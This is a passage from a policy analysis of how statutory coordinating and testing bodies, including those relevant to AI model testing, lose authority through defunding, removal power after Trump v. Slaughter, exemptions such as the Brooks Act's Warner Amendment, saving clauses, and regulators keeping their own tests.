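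The studies can also overstate how often bodies end, because they count most mergers and splits as endings even when the work continues elsewhere. This matters less for a coordinator's own durability than for the survival of a function such as mine inspection, since a body that has merged into another no longer holds the mandate itself.

### Emptying a body without repeal

A founding law seldom guarantees a body permanent funding. In the United States most agencies depend on yearly appropriations, and Congress can close one by not funding it. Congress did this to the Office of Technology Assessment, which it had created in 1972 to advise its members on the scientific and technical effects of laws and programmes. After Republicans won control of Congress, they ended the office's funding in 1995 but did not repeal its founding statute, the Technology Assessment Act.

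Republican leaders said the closure would save money in Congress's own budget. According to Carpenter and Lewis, many Republican members also resented the office's move into subjects outside its original charter, such as health care. The Democratic majority had overlooked that expansion, so the office became vulnerable only when control of Congress changed.

The Bureau of Mines lost its appropriation the same year. Congress dismantled it within three months, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs.

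Outside support can make an agency harder to eliminate. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts* compares four agencies that Congress tried to eliminate in the 1980s and 1990s. The Office of Technology Assessment, the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Interstate Commerce Commission ended, while the National Endowment for the Arts survived, which the article attributes to the network of organisations around it. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, but the explanation fits the Office of Technology Assessment well, because it wrote mainly for members of Congress and few people elsewhere would have missed it. A coordinator that serves only other departments lacks outside support in the same way.

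Lewis's data record the technology office as ending in 1995, so a survival study can detect a budget cut to zero, but it will miss a partial cut, such as the loss of staff at the Pentagon's test office.

A government can also leave the posts empty. This appears to have happened to the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. Congress placed the office in the White House by statute in 2022, and the Trump administration has made no appointments to it since 2025. A law can create the post of director, but the president still has to fill it. Until then, nobody in the office has the standing to call a meeting or object to another department's plan.

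Boards have a version of this problem, and quorum rules can make it worse. A *quorum* is the minimum number of members who must take part before a board can act. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could add quorum rules to more agencies. The Senate could then refuse to confirm new members, which would prevent a president from running a board through a few loyal ones. But a president can also use a quorum rule to stop a board from working, by nominating nobody.

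### Fixed terms after Trump v. Slaughter

Removing a body's leaders is now easier in the United States than at any time since 1935. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The FTC's statute gave commissioners seven-year terms and let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these grounds and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

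On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down that protection by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so officials who use that power act for the president, who can answer for them only if free to dismiss them. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, all of which the Court considers executive work. The decision overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had upheld the FTC's protection.

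Justice Sotomayor's dissent argued that no clause of the Constitution addresses removal and that the founders' views were more varied than the majority acknowledged. She also warned of "chaos" for lower courts and agencies. Dozens of other agencies have similar removal clauses, and the Congressional Research Service considers those clauses likely to be struck down where the agency exercises executive power. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's distinct history.

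For officials covered by the ruling, a fixed term sets when an appointment expires but no longer guarantees time in office. In its discussion of the founders, the Court describes a limited term as "subject to Presidential removal in the interim". A president could therefore dismiss the head of an AI testing body in the first week of a seven-year statutory term, if the post carried executive power. CAISI's director lost his job after four days in April 2026, but this did not depend on the ruling because no statute protected the post.

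The ruling also leaves agencies in place. When the Court has found a removal clause unconstitutional, it has usually struck down only that clause and kept the rest of the statute. The agency keeps its powers, budget and legal duties, but its leaders lose their protection from removal, a change that would not show up in a study of whether agencies survive.

A president may benefit from the power to dismiss agency heads without using it. A 2025 executive order requires independent agencies to send major regulations to a White House office for review before adopting them. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) points out that under *Slaughter* the president can dismiss an agency head who refuses. Most agency heads will probably comply.

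The Court did not decide whether presidents can directly dismiss *inferior officers*, who work under an official below the president. The head of a testing centre inside a department might be one. A federal appeals court was due in the autumn to consider the firing of two immigration judges, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* (2026). Even a ruling for the judges might do little to protect lower officials. The National Law Review notes that a president can tell an agency head to remove a subordinate, and can replace a head who refuses.

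The Court left a possible exception for testing bodies. It said that Congress may still create independent agencies to assist with its own functions, and gave powers "of an investigative and informative nature" as an example of work that may fall outside executive power. A body that tests models and reports to Congress could perhaps keep leaders who are protected from removal, but one that could stop a company from releasing a model almost certainly could not. The Court declined to draw the line, but giving a body more power over companies would probably mean less protection for its leaders. Moving a testing body into the legislative branch would not make it safe either, since the Office of Technology Assessment was in that branch when it lost its funding.

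The ruling also limits what the older studies can predict. Every agency in Lewis's data operated while *Humphrey's Executor* was in force, when a fixed term usually protected an official from early removal. Part of the advantage he found for insulated agencies may have come from protections that courts will no longer enforce. Limits on how many members may come from one party are now also in doubt, according to the National Law Review.

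Congress can also require Senate consent for more posts, prescribe the steps an agency must follow before it acts, or demand more than a simple majority for a board's decisions. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may leave an agency slow or unable to act. Lewis suggested in a 2002 footnote that if governments close agencies so often, detailed statutory instructions, procedures and budgetary devices may protect a policy better than the agency's structure.

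### Protecting bodies that have failed

A law that makes a coordinating body hard to close protects it even if it is useless. Boin and colleagues warn that democracy would suffer if politicians could design an organisation to last for ever, and they quote Lewis's concern that presidents face "an accumulation of agencies over which they have little control". The Supreme Court made a related argument that voters who dislike how officials use power should know whom to blame and be able to remove that person. A testing office could approve dangerous models, or delay harmless ones, for years before anyone could replace its protected leaders.

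The objection is sound, but it assumes that governments mainly close the bodies that fail. They sometimes do, as when Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989 after many of the savings institutions it regulated had collapsed. But the British evidence shows that ministers closed agencies that were performing well and replaced them with agencies that did no better. Politicians also disagree about how to respond to failure. Lewis recounts that when investigators criticised lending at the Reconstruction Finance Corporation in the early 1950s, Democrats mainly wanted to reorganise it and Republicans wanted to abolish it. Leaving coordinators without statutory protection therefore does not ensure that the bad ones are closed, and a good one may be in particular danger because it annoys the departments whose work it checks.

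One common answer is a *sunset date*, on which a body ends unless the legislature renews it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, favours this approach and complains that there is no structured method for closing federal agencies that have outlived their use. It compares them with private businesses, about 10% of which close each year. The comparison works poorly for a coordinator, because a business closes when its customers find something better, while departments may want to close a coordinator because it is doing its job.

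Bodies with sunset dates have not always closed early. The 11 New Deal bodies that had them lasted an average of 21.6 years, which suggests that Congress renewed at least some of them. But when the legislature is busy or divided, opponents who could never pass a repeal can close a body by blocking its renewal. A sunset date five years after the start would also fall at the age when, by Carpenter and Lewis's estimate, agencies are already most at risk.

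A scheduled review reverses the default, so the body continues unless the legislature votes to change or close it. An outside auditor examines the body at fixed intervals and publishes the results. This protects a working coordinator better, but a weak one may survive a string of poor reviews because nobody finds time to act on them. Legislators can reduce that risk by requiring a vote after a critical review. The auditor should check whether departments have changed or delayed decisions because of the coordinator's work, since a body can hold many meetings and publish many reports without affecting any decisions.

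## How mandates pass to the armed and intelligence services

The Brooks Act of 1965 put nearly all federal computer buying under one US agency, the General Services Administration (GSA). Few coordinating bodies have started with a stronger law. The Defense Department won an exemption for military and intelligence computers in 1981, and Congress repealed the Act in 1996, though GSA itself still exists.

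### How the Brooks Act worked

In the 1960s the federal government was one of the largest buyers of computers, and agencies often bought from their existing suppliers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Information Technology Management*, Congress worried that this habit would make one strong manufacturer dominant. The government was also missing out on bulk discounts, and agencies struggled to share data because their machines followed different standards. The law meant to solve these problems was named after Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas.

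The Act, *Public Law 89-306* (1965), directed GSA to "coordinate and provide for" the purchase, lease and maintenance of computers across the government. GSA could move a machine from one agency to another, arrange for several agencies to share it, or run data centres for them. A revolving fund was to pay for this, and agencies would reimburse GSA at roughly cost. The fund may never have had enough capital. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), later asked Congress to demand that GSA and the budget office produce a financial plan that included other ways to capitalise the fund.

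GSA could give a department a *delegation of procurement authority*, which was permission to buy a particular system or type of equipment itself. The Act expressly allowed delegations that were "essential to national defense or national security", so the Pentagon could get its own buying power without a change in the law.

By the 1990s, agencies usually bought under authority delegated by GSA. GSA gave each agency a blanket delegation, usually up to $2.5 million per purchase, and raised or lowered the ceiling according to the agency's record. For larger purchases, the agency had to submit a business case to GSA and wait for approval, as Federal News Network describes, which made GSA's power over those purchases a gate on the ladder of powers.

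The Bureau of the Budget, which became the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in 1970, controlled the system's overall policy and settled disputes between GSA and other agencies. The Commerce Department gave technical advice through its National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, which hosts the AI testing centre. The Congressional Research Service says the National Bureau of Standards was to set standards, but the 1965 text only let the Commerce Secretary recommend them to the president.

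A saving clause in the Act also barred GSA from interfering with an agency's decision about what equipment it needed, including the specifications and the type of machine, or with how the agency used it. This was sensible, since GSA knew little about weather forecasting or tax collection. But it weakened GSA's control over purchases, because a department that wrote a specification only one company could meet had largely decided the purchase before GSA saw the request.

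A 1975 GAO audit, which GAO later cited in a legal opinion on delegations, found that centralising the management and purchase of computers under GSA had produced significant savings. The audit also called for further centralisation, so the work was still incomplete ten years after the Act.

### Why departments complained of delay

Frank McDonough, a former senior GSA official, recalled in Nextgov's *Clinger-Cohen and the end of the Brooks Act* (2016) that "industry liked the Brooks Act, agencies did not". Agencies particularly disliked having to ask for a delegation.

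The best figures on the delay come from GAO's *Information Technology* (1995), a survey covering 2,720 contracts worth almost $16 billion. Agencies waited about 30 to 40 days for a delegation on contracts under $2.5 million and 60 to 90 days on larger ones. GSA recorded an average of 13 days, but it started counting only when it accepted a request as ready for review. GAO started when the agency's contracting office approved the request, so its figures include the time requests spent moving up through the agency's own headquarters, for which GSA was not responsible.

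Even 90 days was a small part of the process. Contracts of $25 million or more took an average of 669 days to award. Losing bidders and other companies challenged 44% of these contracts, and the challenged ones took 222 days longer than the rest. Large contracts open to full competition took 708 days, compared with 295 for those that went to a single chosen supplier. Much of the time therefore came from competition, which the Act was supposed to encourage. But agencies could fairly blame the Brooks system for some of the challenges, because companies could bring them to GSA's own appeals board, among other places.

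A long review is easier to defend if it catches bad purchases, but GAO's *ADP Procurements* (1991) found that GSA's reviews often failed to do so. (ADP, or automatic data processing, was the official term for computing.) The reviews were poorly focused, GSA had staffing problems, and agencies still ended up with badly designed and badly managed purchases. Departments also had good reason to resent waiting for GSA's approval, because GSA struggled to buy its own computers. According to GAO's *Fragmented Management Hinders GSA Ability To Acquire Internal ADP Resources* (July 1981), GSA lost senior managers so often that it kept extending old contracts without competition.

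### The Warner Amendment

The Defense Department's exemption from the Brooks Act came after a series of false alarms. On 9 November 1979, test data entered the live missile warning system of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), and the screens showed a mass attack. In June 1980 a faulty component caused two more false alerts. Supporters in the Senate used these failures as a main argument for exempting military computers.

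GAO investigated and found no link between the failures and the purchasing rules. GSA had already granted two delegations for the interim repairs. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) blamed fragmented management, with eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. It also blamed the military's own central rule on computers, an order from the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff that NORAD use a standard military computer that was inadequate for its mission.

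Thomas Morris, an assistant to the head of GAO, repeated these findings to a House subcommittee on 3 June 1981. Morris (1981) added that GAO had documented planning and management problems in more than 100 reports on Defense Department computer buying since 1965. He asked Congress to wait for government-wide purchasing reform.

Congress went ahead anyway and put the exemption into the annual defence authorisation act, *Public Law 97-86* (1981), which became law on 1 December. Known as the Warner Amendment after Senator John Warner of Virginia, it removed Defense Department purchases from the Brooks Act if the equipment or services

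- involved intelligence activities;
- involved code-making or code-breaking for national security;
- involved the command and control of military forces;
- were an integral part of a weapon or weapons system; or
- were critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions.

The fifth category excluded routine business systems, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel. Putting the exemption in a defence bill also made it more likely to pass, because Congress passes a defence bill every year and few members want to vote against it over computer purchasing.

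The first two categories were fairly clear, but "command and control" and "critical" were not. GAO's *Agreement Needed on DOD Guidelines For Exempting Certain ADP Equipment And Service* (1982) reports that the Army and Navy proposed to exempt systems closely tied to mobilisation and combat readiness, while the Defense Logistics Agency proposed to exempt those needed to sustain military operations. A supply database could easily qualify under those readings. The NSA told the Pentagon that it would keep using its existing procedures, and the Pentagon's advanced research agency wrote that it had no exempt systems and planned none.

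In February 1982 the Deputy Secretary of Defense issued interim guidelines that warned the services against attaching a small exempt task to an ordinary system to exempt the whole system. But the guidelines also exempted mapping, ports, airlift, military communications, and everything in or directly supporting the worldwide command system. GAO pointed out that one upgrade within that command system would improve passenger reservations for military flights.

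The guidelines also let senior Defense officials decide doubtful cases. Without an outside check, the department would decide the scope of an exemption that benefited it. GAO wanted the department to get formal agreement on the exemption's boundary from OMB and GSA, and wanted OMB to monitor how the department applied it.

The law later provided a partial check. By 1986 it let GSA's appeals board (the GSBCA) decide whether a disputed purchase fell under the Brooks Act (*Cyberchron Corporation v. The United States*, 1989). In another dispute, the board considered whether the exemption covered Navy computers that ran a tactical database and a decision aid. The board could rule only if a company brought a protest, so when no bidder objected, the department's own reading usually stood.

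### Did the exemption save time?

GAO's *ADP Procurement* (1986) examined the 141 purchases that the Defense Department had made under the amendment since 1981. It found no significant difference between these and Brooks Act purchases in total acquisition time or in how often they were competitive. GAO initially concluded that acquisition time was no reason to extend the exemption to all Defense computers.

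Its 1995 survey, which separated contracts by size, found savings on the larger ones.

| Contract value | Defense contracts in sample | Share exempt | Average days, Brooks Act | Average days, exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 to $250,000 | 1,304 | 51% | 155 | 156 |
| $250,000 to $2.5 million | 299 | 50% | 302 | 205 |
| $2.5 million to $25 million | 77 | 53% | 369 | 321 |
| $25 million and more | 34 | 42% | 754 | 575 |

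The largest exempt contracts took 179 fewer days. Skipping GSA's approval can explain at most about half of that difference, because agencies waited no more than about 90 days for it. Exempt contracts may also have had fewer competitors or protests, and GAO did not adjust for these differences. The averages for the largest contracts come from only 34 cases, so a few very slow purchases could have shifted them considerably.

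The complaints were partly right. The approval process added weeks or months to large purchases, and GSA often provided little useful scrutiny. But the process did not cause the false missile alerts, and the exemption did not affect the small contracts that made up most of the sample.

### Repeal in 1996

After 1981 the Brooks Act still covered civilian agencies and the Pentagon's business systems. By the early 1990s its opponents had begun to argue that computers were changing faster than the government could buy them. The Congressional Research Service explains that slow purchasing left agencies installing obsolete systems, and that agencies' needs had become too varied for one set of rules. The original fear of a single dominant manufacturer had also faded.

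GSA's leaders did little to defend its role. In January 1996, while the repeal bill's future was still uncertain, OMB said that an executive order could achieve most of the changes. Route Fifty's *Without IT Service, agencies are left to their own devices* (1996) quotes Robert Woods, a GSA commissioner, calling the changes inevitable. He admitted that GSA, which had controlled agencies' computer purchases for 30 years, had never put its Brooks Act methods to "an acid test of quantifiable pay-offs".

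President Clinton signed the repeal on 10 February 1996, again as part of a defence authorisation act. Congress later named the repealing legislation the Clinger-Cohen Act after its main sponsors, Representative William Clinger and Senator William Cohen. The repeal takes up one sentence of the Act, which also gave agency heads their own authority to buy computers, required major agencies to appoint chief information officers, and made OMB responsible for coordinating policy.

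In a letter of 17 July, GSA (1996) told agencies that on 7 August it would abolish its computing regulations and delegations programme and shut down the government-wide inventory of equipment. It had already ended its purchasing and management reviews. NIST would take over responsibility for telecommunications standards.

Clinger-Cohen expressly kept one compulsory programme, FTS2000, the government's long-distance telephone and data network. Agencies still had to use it because a separate law prohibited them from spending money on services outside the programme unless GSA granted an exception. GSA's power over computers, by contrast, had depended on departments asking permission.

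The armed services had already taken their part of the mandate in 1981. When the rest was repealed in 1996, every department gained control of its own purchases. The results were uneven. In 2002 the Congressional Research Service reported that low salaries, high turnover and budget disputes were holding back the new chief information officers.

The Warner exemption outlived the Act it had weakened. Its five categories remain in the U.S. Code as part of the definition of a "national security system". Clinger-Cohen largely excludes these systems from its general rules for managing technology, and OMB's 2025 memorandum on agencies' use of AI also leaves out AI used in them. Categories that Congress wrote to speed up computer purchases in the 1980s therefore still limit central oversight of AI.

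### The partial return to GSA in 2025

President Trump moved some buying back to GSA with Executive Order 14240 of 20 March 2025. The order required agencies to propose how GSA could buy common goods and services for them, from office supplies to software. It also required OMB to make GSA the executive agent, or manager, of all government-wide contracts for information technology, which every department can use. Several agencies had been running their own.

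The Clinger-Cohen Act, which ended GSA's monopoly, also lets OMB return some of the work to GSA by choosing it as an executive agent. AI companies soon used this central channel. In August 2025 GSA announced agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic would offer their models to federal agencies for $1.

The order is much weaker than the Brooks Act. Agencies keep their own legal authority to buy computers, and GSA can decline to take over a contract if a transfer would interrupt services. A later president could also reverse the order without Congress. This time, GSA does offer departments a low price that they don't have to negotiate. But the order does not give GSA the power to check whether a model suits the department that buys it.

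### How two small losses add up

A coordinator can lose most of its work without a repeal. Suppose a law puts all 100 units of a government's computing under a central buyer. The legislature then exempts defence, which uses 45 units. To shorten its queue, the central buyer delegates half of the remaining 55 to other departments, which leaves it with 27.5.

100 × (1 − 0.45) × (1 − 0.5) = 27.5

Neither step took more than half of what the buyer had at the time, but the buyer now controls just over a quarter of the original amount. If the office costs $11 million a year to run, its overhead rises from $110,000 to $400,000 per unit. Suppliers have less reason to give it a discount, and the remaining departments have a stronger case for leaving.

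The buyer can get back to 55 units by withdrawing its delegations, but only the legislature can give back the other 45. A delegation may set conditions and require reports, as many of GSA's did, so the buyer keeps some influence over delegated work if it has enough staff to read the reports.

Actual losses of authority are harder to measure because the result depends on whether one counts contracts or their value. Exempt contracts made up more than half of the Defense Department's computer contracts in the 1995 survey but only 26% of their value. Across all agencies, contracts under $2.5 million made up 91% of contracts but about 4% of the money. GSA could therefore let agencies make most small purchases themselves and still review nearly all the spending outside the exemption. The same approach would work less well for AI testing, because a cheap subscription can give a department access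 to a very capable model.

### The saving clause in the 2004 intelligence law

A saving clause can give departments grounds to resist each of a coordinator's decisions, even while leaving the coordinator's mandate intact. Section 1018 of the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 is one of the clearest examples.

Congress passed that law after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to make the intelligence agencies work together. It created a Director of National Intelligence to lead them and gave the director an important role in their budgets. But several of the largest agencies, including the NSA, belong to the Defense Department. Duncan Hunter, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, held up the bill because he feared it would interfere with the military chain of command. Section 1018 was part of the compromise that let the bill pass.

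The section requires the president to issue guidelines for the director's powers that respect and do "not abrogate the statutory responsibilities" of department heads. It lists some of the laws behind those responsibilities, including the one that gives the Secretary of Defense authority over the whole department. Because the section does not define "abrogate", it could be read narrowly, to forbid the director only from taking over a secretary's legal duties, or broadly, to cover almost any instruction a secretary dislikes.

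Suppose the director orders all intelligence agencies to move to one shared computing system. The NSA objects that the system would slow its support for troops. The Secretary of Defense agrees, and argues that the order abrogates his responsibilities because the law makes him responsible for the NSA's people, equipment and readiness. The director replies that sharing computers is the kind of coordination Congress wanted. Section 1018 does not settle which of them is right, and the NSA can keep its own system running while they argue.

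President George W. Bush tried to limit this problem in July 2008 with Executive Order 13470, which required intelligence agencies to carry out the director's instructions. A department head who believed an instruction violated section 1018 had to take the matter to the director, the National Security Council or the president. This helps the director because the department now has to raise and defend its objection, but the outcome still depends on whether the president wants to overrule the Secretary of Defense. The director may also avoid giving orders that would start such a fight, and those decisions leave no public record.

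One good reason for such a clause is that a general who depends on NSA intelligence during a battle should not have to wait while two officials in Washington disagree about who commands the agency. But section 1018 protects department heads' authority in general, not only in combat. A narrower clause could protect urgent military operations and leave the director free to set rules for routine matters such as shared computers. The Brooks Act's more specific saving clause named the decisions that belonged to the agencies, and the Act sent disputes to the budget office.

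### Two coordinators inside the Defense Department

Coordinators can also lose their position within a single department. The High Performance Computing Modernization Program began in 1992, after Congress told the Defense Department to improve computing at its laboratories. It buys supercomputers and divides time on them among researchers and test engineers from all the services. The Office of the Secretary of Defense ran it at first. In fiscal year 2012 it moved to the Army, which manages it through an engineering research centre in Vicksburg, Mississippi.

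The programme kept its mandate and still serves the Navy and Air Force. Its main risk is financial, because its money is now in the Army's research budget, where it competes with projects that benefit only the Army. An Army budget officer gains little from paying for Navy simulations. Congress has added money to the Army's request in several years, but the programme cannot count on this every year.

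The Defense Department created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018, under its chief information officer, to speed up the use of AI and coordinate work across the services. In the defence authorisation act for 2021, Congress moved the centre under the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-highest official, and gave it the power to award its own contracts, up to $75 million a year.

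In December 2021, less than a year after that act became law, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the department to create a Chief Digital and AI Office. By June 2022 it had absorbed the centre, along with the department's data office and a team of software engineers. The merger made sense because the services' incompatible ways of storing data had often stalled AI projects. The centre stopped being a separate body after four years, but the new office took over its work and, like the centre, reported to the deputy secretary.

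In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the office down a level, placing it under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who now also sits on Trump's Super Intelligence Force. The office was still doing substantial work at the time. A month earlier it had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

The office's new position may help it turn research into working systems, because Michael also oversees the department's research agencies. But the deputy secretary has a central role in deciding the services' budgets, and an under secretary such as Michael has less power over them. Neither the office nor the centre it replaced has controlled officers' promotions, which the Goldwater-Nichols reform of 1986 used to make the services cooperate. If the Army prefers to build its own AI system, the office can offer money,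 data or a ready contract, but it may need the deputy secretary to make the Army accept them.

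## How sector regulators set aside a testing coordinator

A sector regulator can often set aside a testing coordinator without a change in the law, because the regulator's own statute already makes it responsible for the final decision. The Defense Department, by contrast, needed an act of Congress to take its computers out of the Brooks Act. Three US coordinators of safety science, all with a basis in statute, have had to work with regulators that held the final decision. The Federal Radiation Council advised on radiation limits from 1959 to 1970. The Interagency Testing Committee picks out chemicals that need safety tests. The Interagency Coordinating Committee on the Validation of Alternative Methods (ICCVAM) reviews tests that could replace or reduce experiments on animals.

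### Why a regulator keeps its own test

Suppose a central office recommends that a medicines regulator replace its long-used laboratory test for skin damage with a new one. The old test misses three of every 100 harmful creams and the new one misses two, so switching would keep one more harmful cream off the market. But the old test might have caught the two creams that the new one misses. Patients injured by those creams could then blame the switch, while nobody would notice the three harmful creams that the new test stopped and the old one would have missed.

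Legislators and the press will also blame the regulator, and a court reviewing its approval will ask whether it had good reason to rely on the test. The central office will probably escape most of this because it had no legal duty to keep the cream off the market.

A regulator can turn down a better common test in good faith because keeping the old one is safer for the regulator. Its staff know from years of results what a borderline reading means, and they may have to defend earlier decisions based on the same test. Companies pay for the testing, and they and their customers bear the delay. A company can object to needless testing, but it may prefer running one more test to arguing with the agency that approves its products.

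### The Federal Radiation Council

President Eisenhower (1959) set up the council by executive order on 14 August. Its four members were the Secretaries of Defense, of Commerce, and of Health, Education, and Welfare, and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which made nuclear weapons and regulated civilian reactors. Within six weeks Congress established the council in law and added a fifth named member. *Public Law 86-373* (U.S. Congress, 1959) lists coordinating radiation standards "for the guidance of Federal agencies" among its purposes.

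The Federal Radiation Council's task was only to advise the president, and its advice included guidance that agencies could use when they wrote their own radiation standards. Agencies had no deadline for answering. The council sent its first set of recommendations in a memorandum, *Radiation Protection Guidance for Federal Agencies*. According to EPA's *About Federal Guidance*, later guidance covered subjects from the exposure of the general public to estimates of fallout.

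No one appears to have counted how many agencies changed a limit because of the guidance. The AEC kept setting its own standards for workers and for people exposed to radiation from the operations it licensed. Its chairman also sat on the council, so the agency that strict guidance would have affected most helped write the guidance.

In 1970 a government reorganisation abolished the council and gave its advisory work to the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). EPA also received the AEC's authority to set general environmental standards for radiation, so it could both advise and, for part of the field, set binding rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, kept its own standards. The NRC says it also enforces EPA's general standards at the sites it regulates.

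The next coordinator was the Radiation Policy Council, formed under President Carter and chaired by EPA's Administrator. The NRC reported that the council had been inactive and had no funding in fiscal year 1982. The government abolished it that August. Another interagency committee took on similar functions but had not yet met when the NRC described it.

### The Interagency Testing Committee

Congress created the Interagency Testing Committee in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. EPA's *Interagency Testing Committee* describes it as an independent committee that advises EPA's Administrator. Its ten statutory members include EPA, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the workplace safety and consumer product regulators, and several research bodies. Four other government bodies, including the Department of War, are liaison members.

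Many of these agencies need data on the same chemicals, and the Act gives EPA broad powers to make manufacturers produce it. The committee therefore meets every six months to agree which chemicals should have priority. It puts them on a Priority Testing List and sends any changes to EPA's Administrator for action. Manufacturers don't have to test a listed chemical until EPA writes a rule, issues an order or negotiates an enforceable agreement with them.

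GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) found that fourteen years after the Act, the committee and EPA had identified fewer than 1% of more than 60,000 chemicals for testing. EPA had complete test data for only six chemicals and had not finished assessing them. Committee members often missed meetings, and GAO thought their absence might have deprived the committee of data it needed.

Low attendance fits the regulators' incentives, since work on the common list takes officials away from the chemicals their own agencies must regulate. But EPA's backlog mattered more, because an agency that had completed six cases would have had little use for a longer list. GAO had recommended in 1984 that EPA finish its test rules within 12 to 18 months, and in 1990 it asked for enough staff to do so. GAO later marked that recommendation as implemented, although the same entry says EPA still lacked the resources to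 finish the rules in a reasonable time.

The latest published report is the *Seventy-Fourth Report of the TSCA Interagency Testing Committee* (2021). The committee met in May 2020, but the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, did not publish the results until April 2021. By then the committee's list already held more than 100 chemicals, including 25 flame retardants of one type and nine substances to which children near hazardous waste sites may be exposed.

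In the law firm note *EPA OIG Will Evaluate TSCA Priority Testing List*, Bergeson and Hutton (2026) found no reports from after April 2021 on EPA's website. On a six-monthly schedule, there should have been ten more by mid-2026. EPA's page, updated in March 2026, still says the reports arrive every six months.

After a complaint to its hotline, EPA's inspector general opened an evaluation in August 2026. It covers how far the committee updates the list every six months and how far EPA deals with the chemicals on it, according to *Notification* (Bergstrand, 2026). The gap in reports looks like a sign that the committee has been weakened, but it may also have become less necessary. Current law lets other federal agencies ask EPA directly for the toxicity data they need for their own regulation, so an agency with an urgent problem has little reason to wait for 13 others to agree.

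### ICCVAM and the duty to reply

ICCVAM's founders tried to address the regulators' reluctance directly. The National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, a research institute, set up the committee in 1997, and Congress made it permanent in 2000. It has 15 named member agencies, including EPA, FDA and the Department of Defense. The committee has no laboratories of its own and reviews methods that others have developed and tested. A small support centre, NICEATM, runs its work.

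Under U.S. Congress' *ICCVAM Authorization Act of 2000* (2000), the Secretary of Health and Human Services sends ICCVAM's recommendation on a new test, which summarises an expert peer review, to each agency concerned. Each agency has 180 days to report its findings in writing and identify any of its rules or guidelines where the new test could replace or supplement an animal test. The committee must publish both its recommendation and the agencies' replies.

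The agency must adopt the recommendation unless it decides that

- the test lacks biological relevance for the agency's regulatory goal;
- the data would be less plentiful or of lower scientific value than data from the current test;
- the agency does not require tests for that kind of chemical or effect; or
- the test is unacceptable for the agency's needs and its mandate from Congress.

The regulator makes each of these decisions itself, and the fourth ground is broad enough to cover most refusals. A saving clause also lets agencies keep "final authority" over how they use a recommended test. The Act sets a deadline for replying to a recommendation but none for adopting it, which makes the duty to adopt much weaker than the duty to reply.

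Most agencies answered close to the 180-day deadline when a recommendation of 28 February 2008 proposed that researchers consider tests on cells before choosing the first dose in an animal experiment. NICEATM-ICCVAM's *Recommendations and Agency Responses* records replies for all 15 agencies, counting a letter that the host institute wrote to its own file. The Agriculture Department answered in April and the Energy Department in June, but ten of the 15 replies date from between 21 August and 5 September. Six replies came after 26 August, the 180th day after the recommendation's date, but most of those may still have been on time because the law counts from the day an agency receives the recommendation.

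Other rounds took between four and nine months, according to a status page by NICEATM-ICCVAM.

| Recommendation sent | Subject | Replies complete | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1999, before the Act | A test for chemical burns to the skin | October 1999 | 4 months |
| March 2003 | Tests for poisoning by mouth | December 2003 | 9 months |
| October 2007 | Tests for severe eye damage | May 2008 | 7 months |
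| February 2008 | Cell tests for choosing first doses | September 2008 | 6 months |
| September 2010 | Several methods for eye safety | March 2011 | 6 months |

The agencies answered in every round, whereas there is no evidence that agencies always responded to the Federal Radiation Council's guidance. But the shortest wait came before the 180-day deadline existed, so the Act probably did more to ensure that agencies answered than to make them answer sooner. Agencies may also treat the deadline as the normal date for replying.

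### Accepted tests and unused tests

By ICCVAM's own count, US and international regulators had accepted every method it recommended (Birnbaum and Stokes, *ICCVAM*, 2010). By the same count, the committee had contributed to 33 accepted methods, 17 of them after its full formal evaluation. A later notice put the total at more than 50 (Federal Register, 2012). One of the accepted methods, for measuring how poisonous a substance is, needs seven animals on average, compared with up to 200 for the test it replaced. EPA, FDA and the consumer product regulator also accepted a skin allergy test that the committee recommended in 1999 (Federal Register, 2010).

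Sandler (2010), who worked for the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, called the committee ineffective in *ICCVAM* and accused it of ignoring its mandate from Congress. Three years later, Linda Birnbaum, who headed the committee's host institute and had co-written the 2010 defence, made part of the same criticism. In *15 Years Out*, Birnbaum (2013) reported a growing concern about "the lack of implementation of ICCVAM-recommended methods" and added that regulatory use of alternatives still lagged despite workshops, grants and help for the people developing them.

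Her two accounts can both be right. A regulator accepts a method by agreeing to consider its results, but companies may keep submitting the older test because they know reviewers trust it. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence of how many animal tests the new method replaces. The committee also chose which tests to recommend. Its reviews found several eye tests too inaccurate for the proposed use, and a committee of regulators is unlikely to recommend a test its members plan to refuse. Both kinds of selection would raise the acceptance rate even if the committee never changed a reluctant regulator's mind.

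The agencies did not collect the figures that would settle more of this dispute. In 2019 GAO found that ICCVAM and its members had not routinely measured how their efforts affected animal use, as ICCVAM (2021) acknowledged. GAO's *Animal Use in Research* recommended a working group to develop such measures and report them publicly, and the health department agreed.

### Handing the agenda to the regulators

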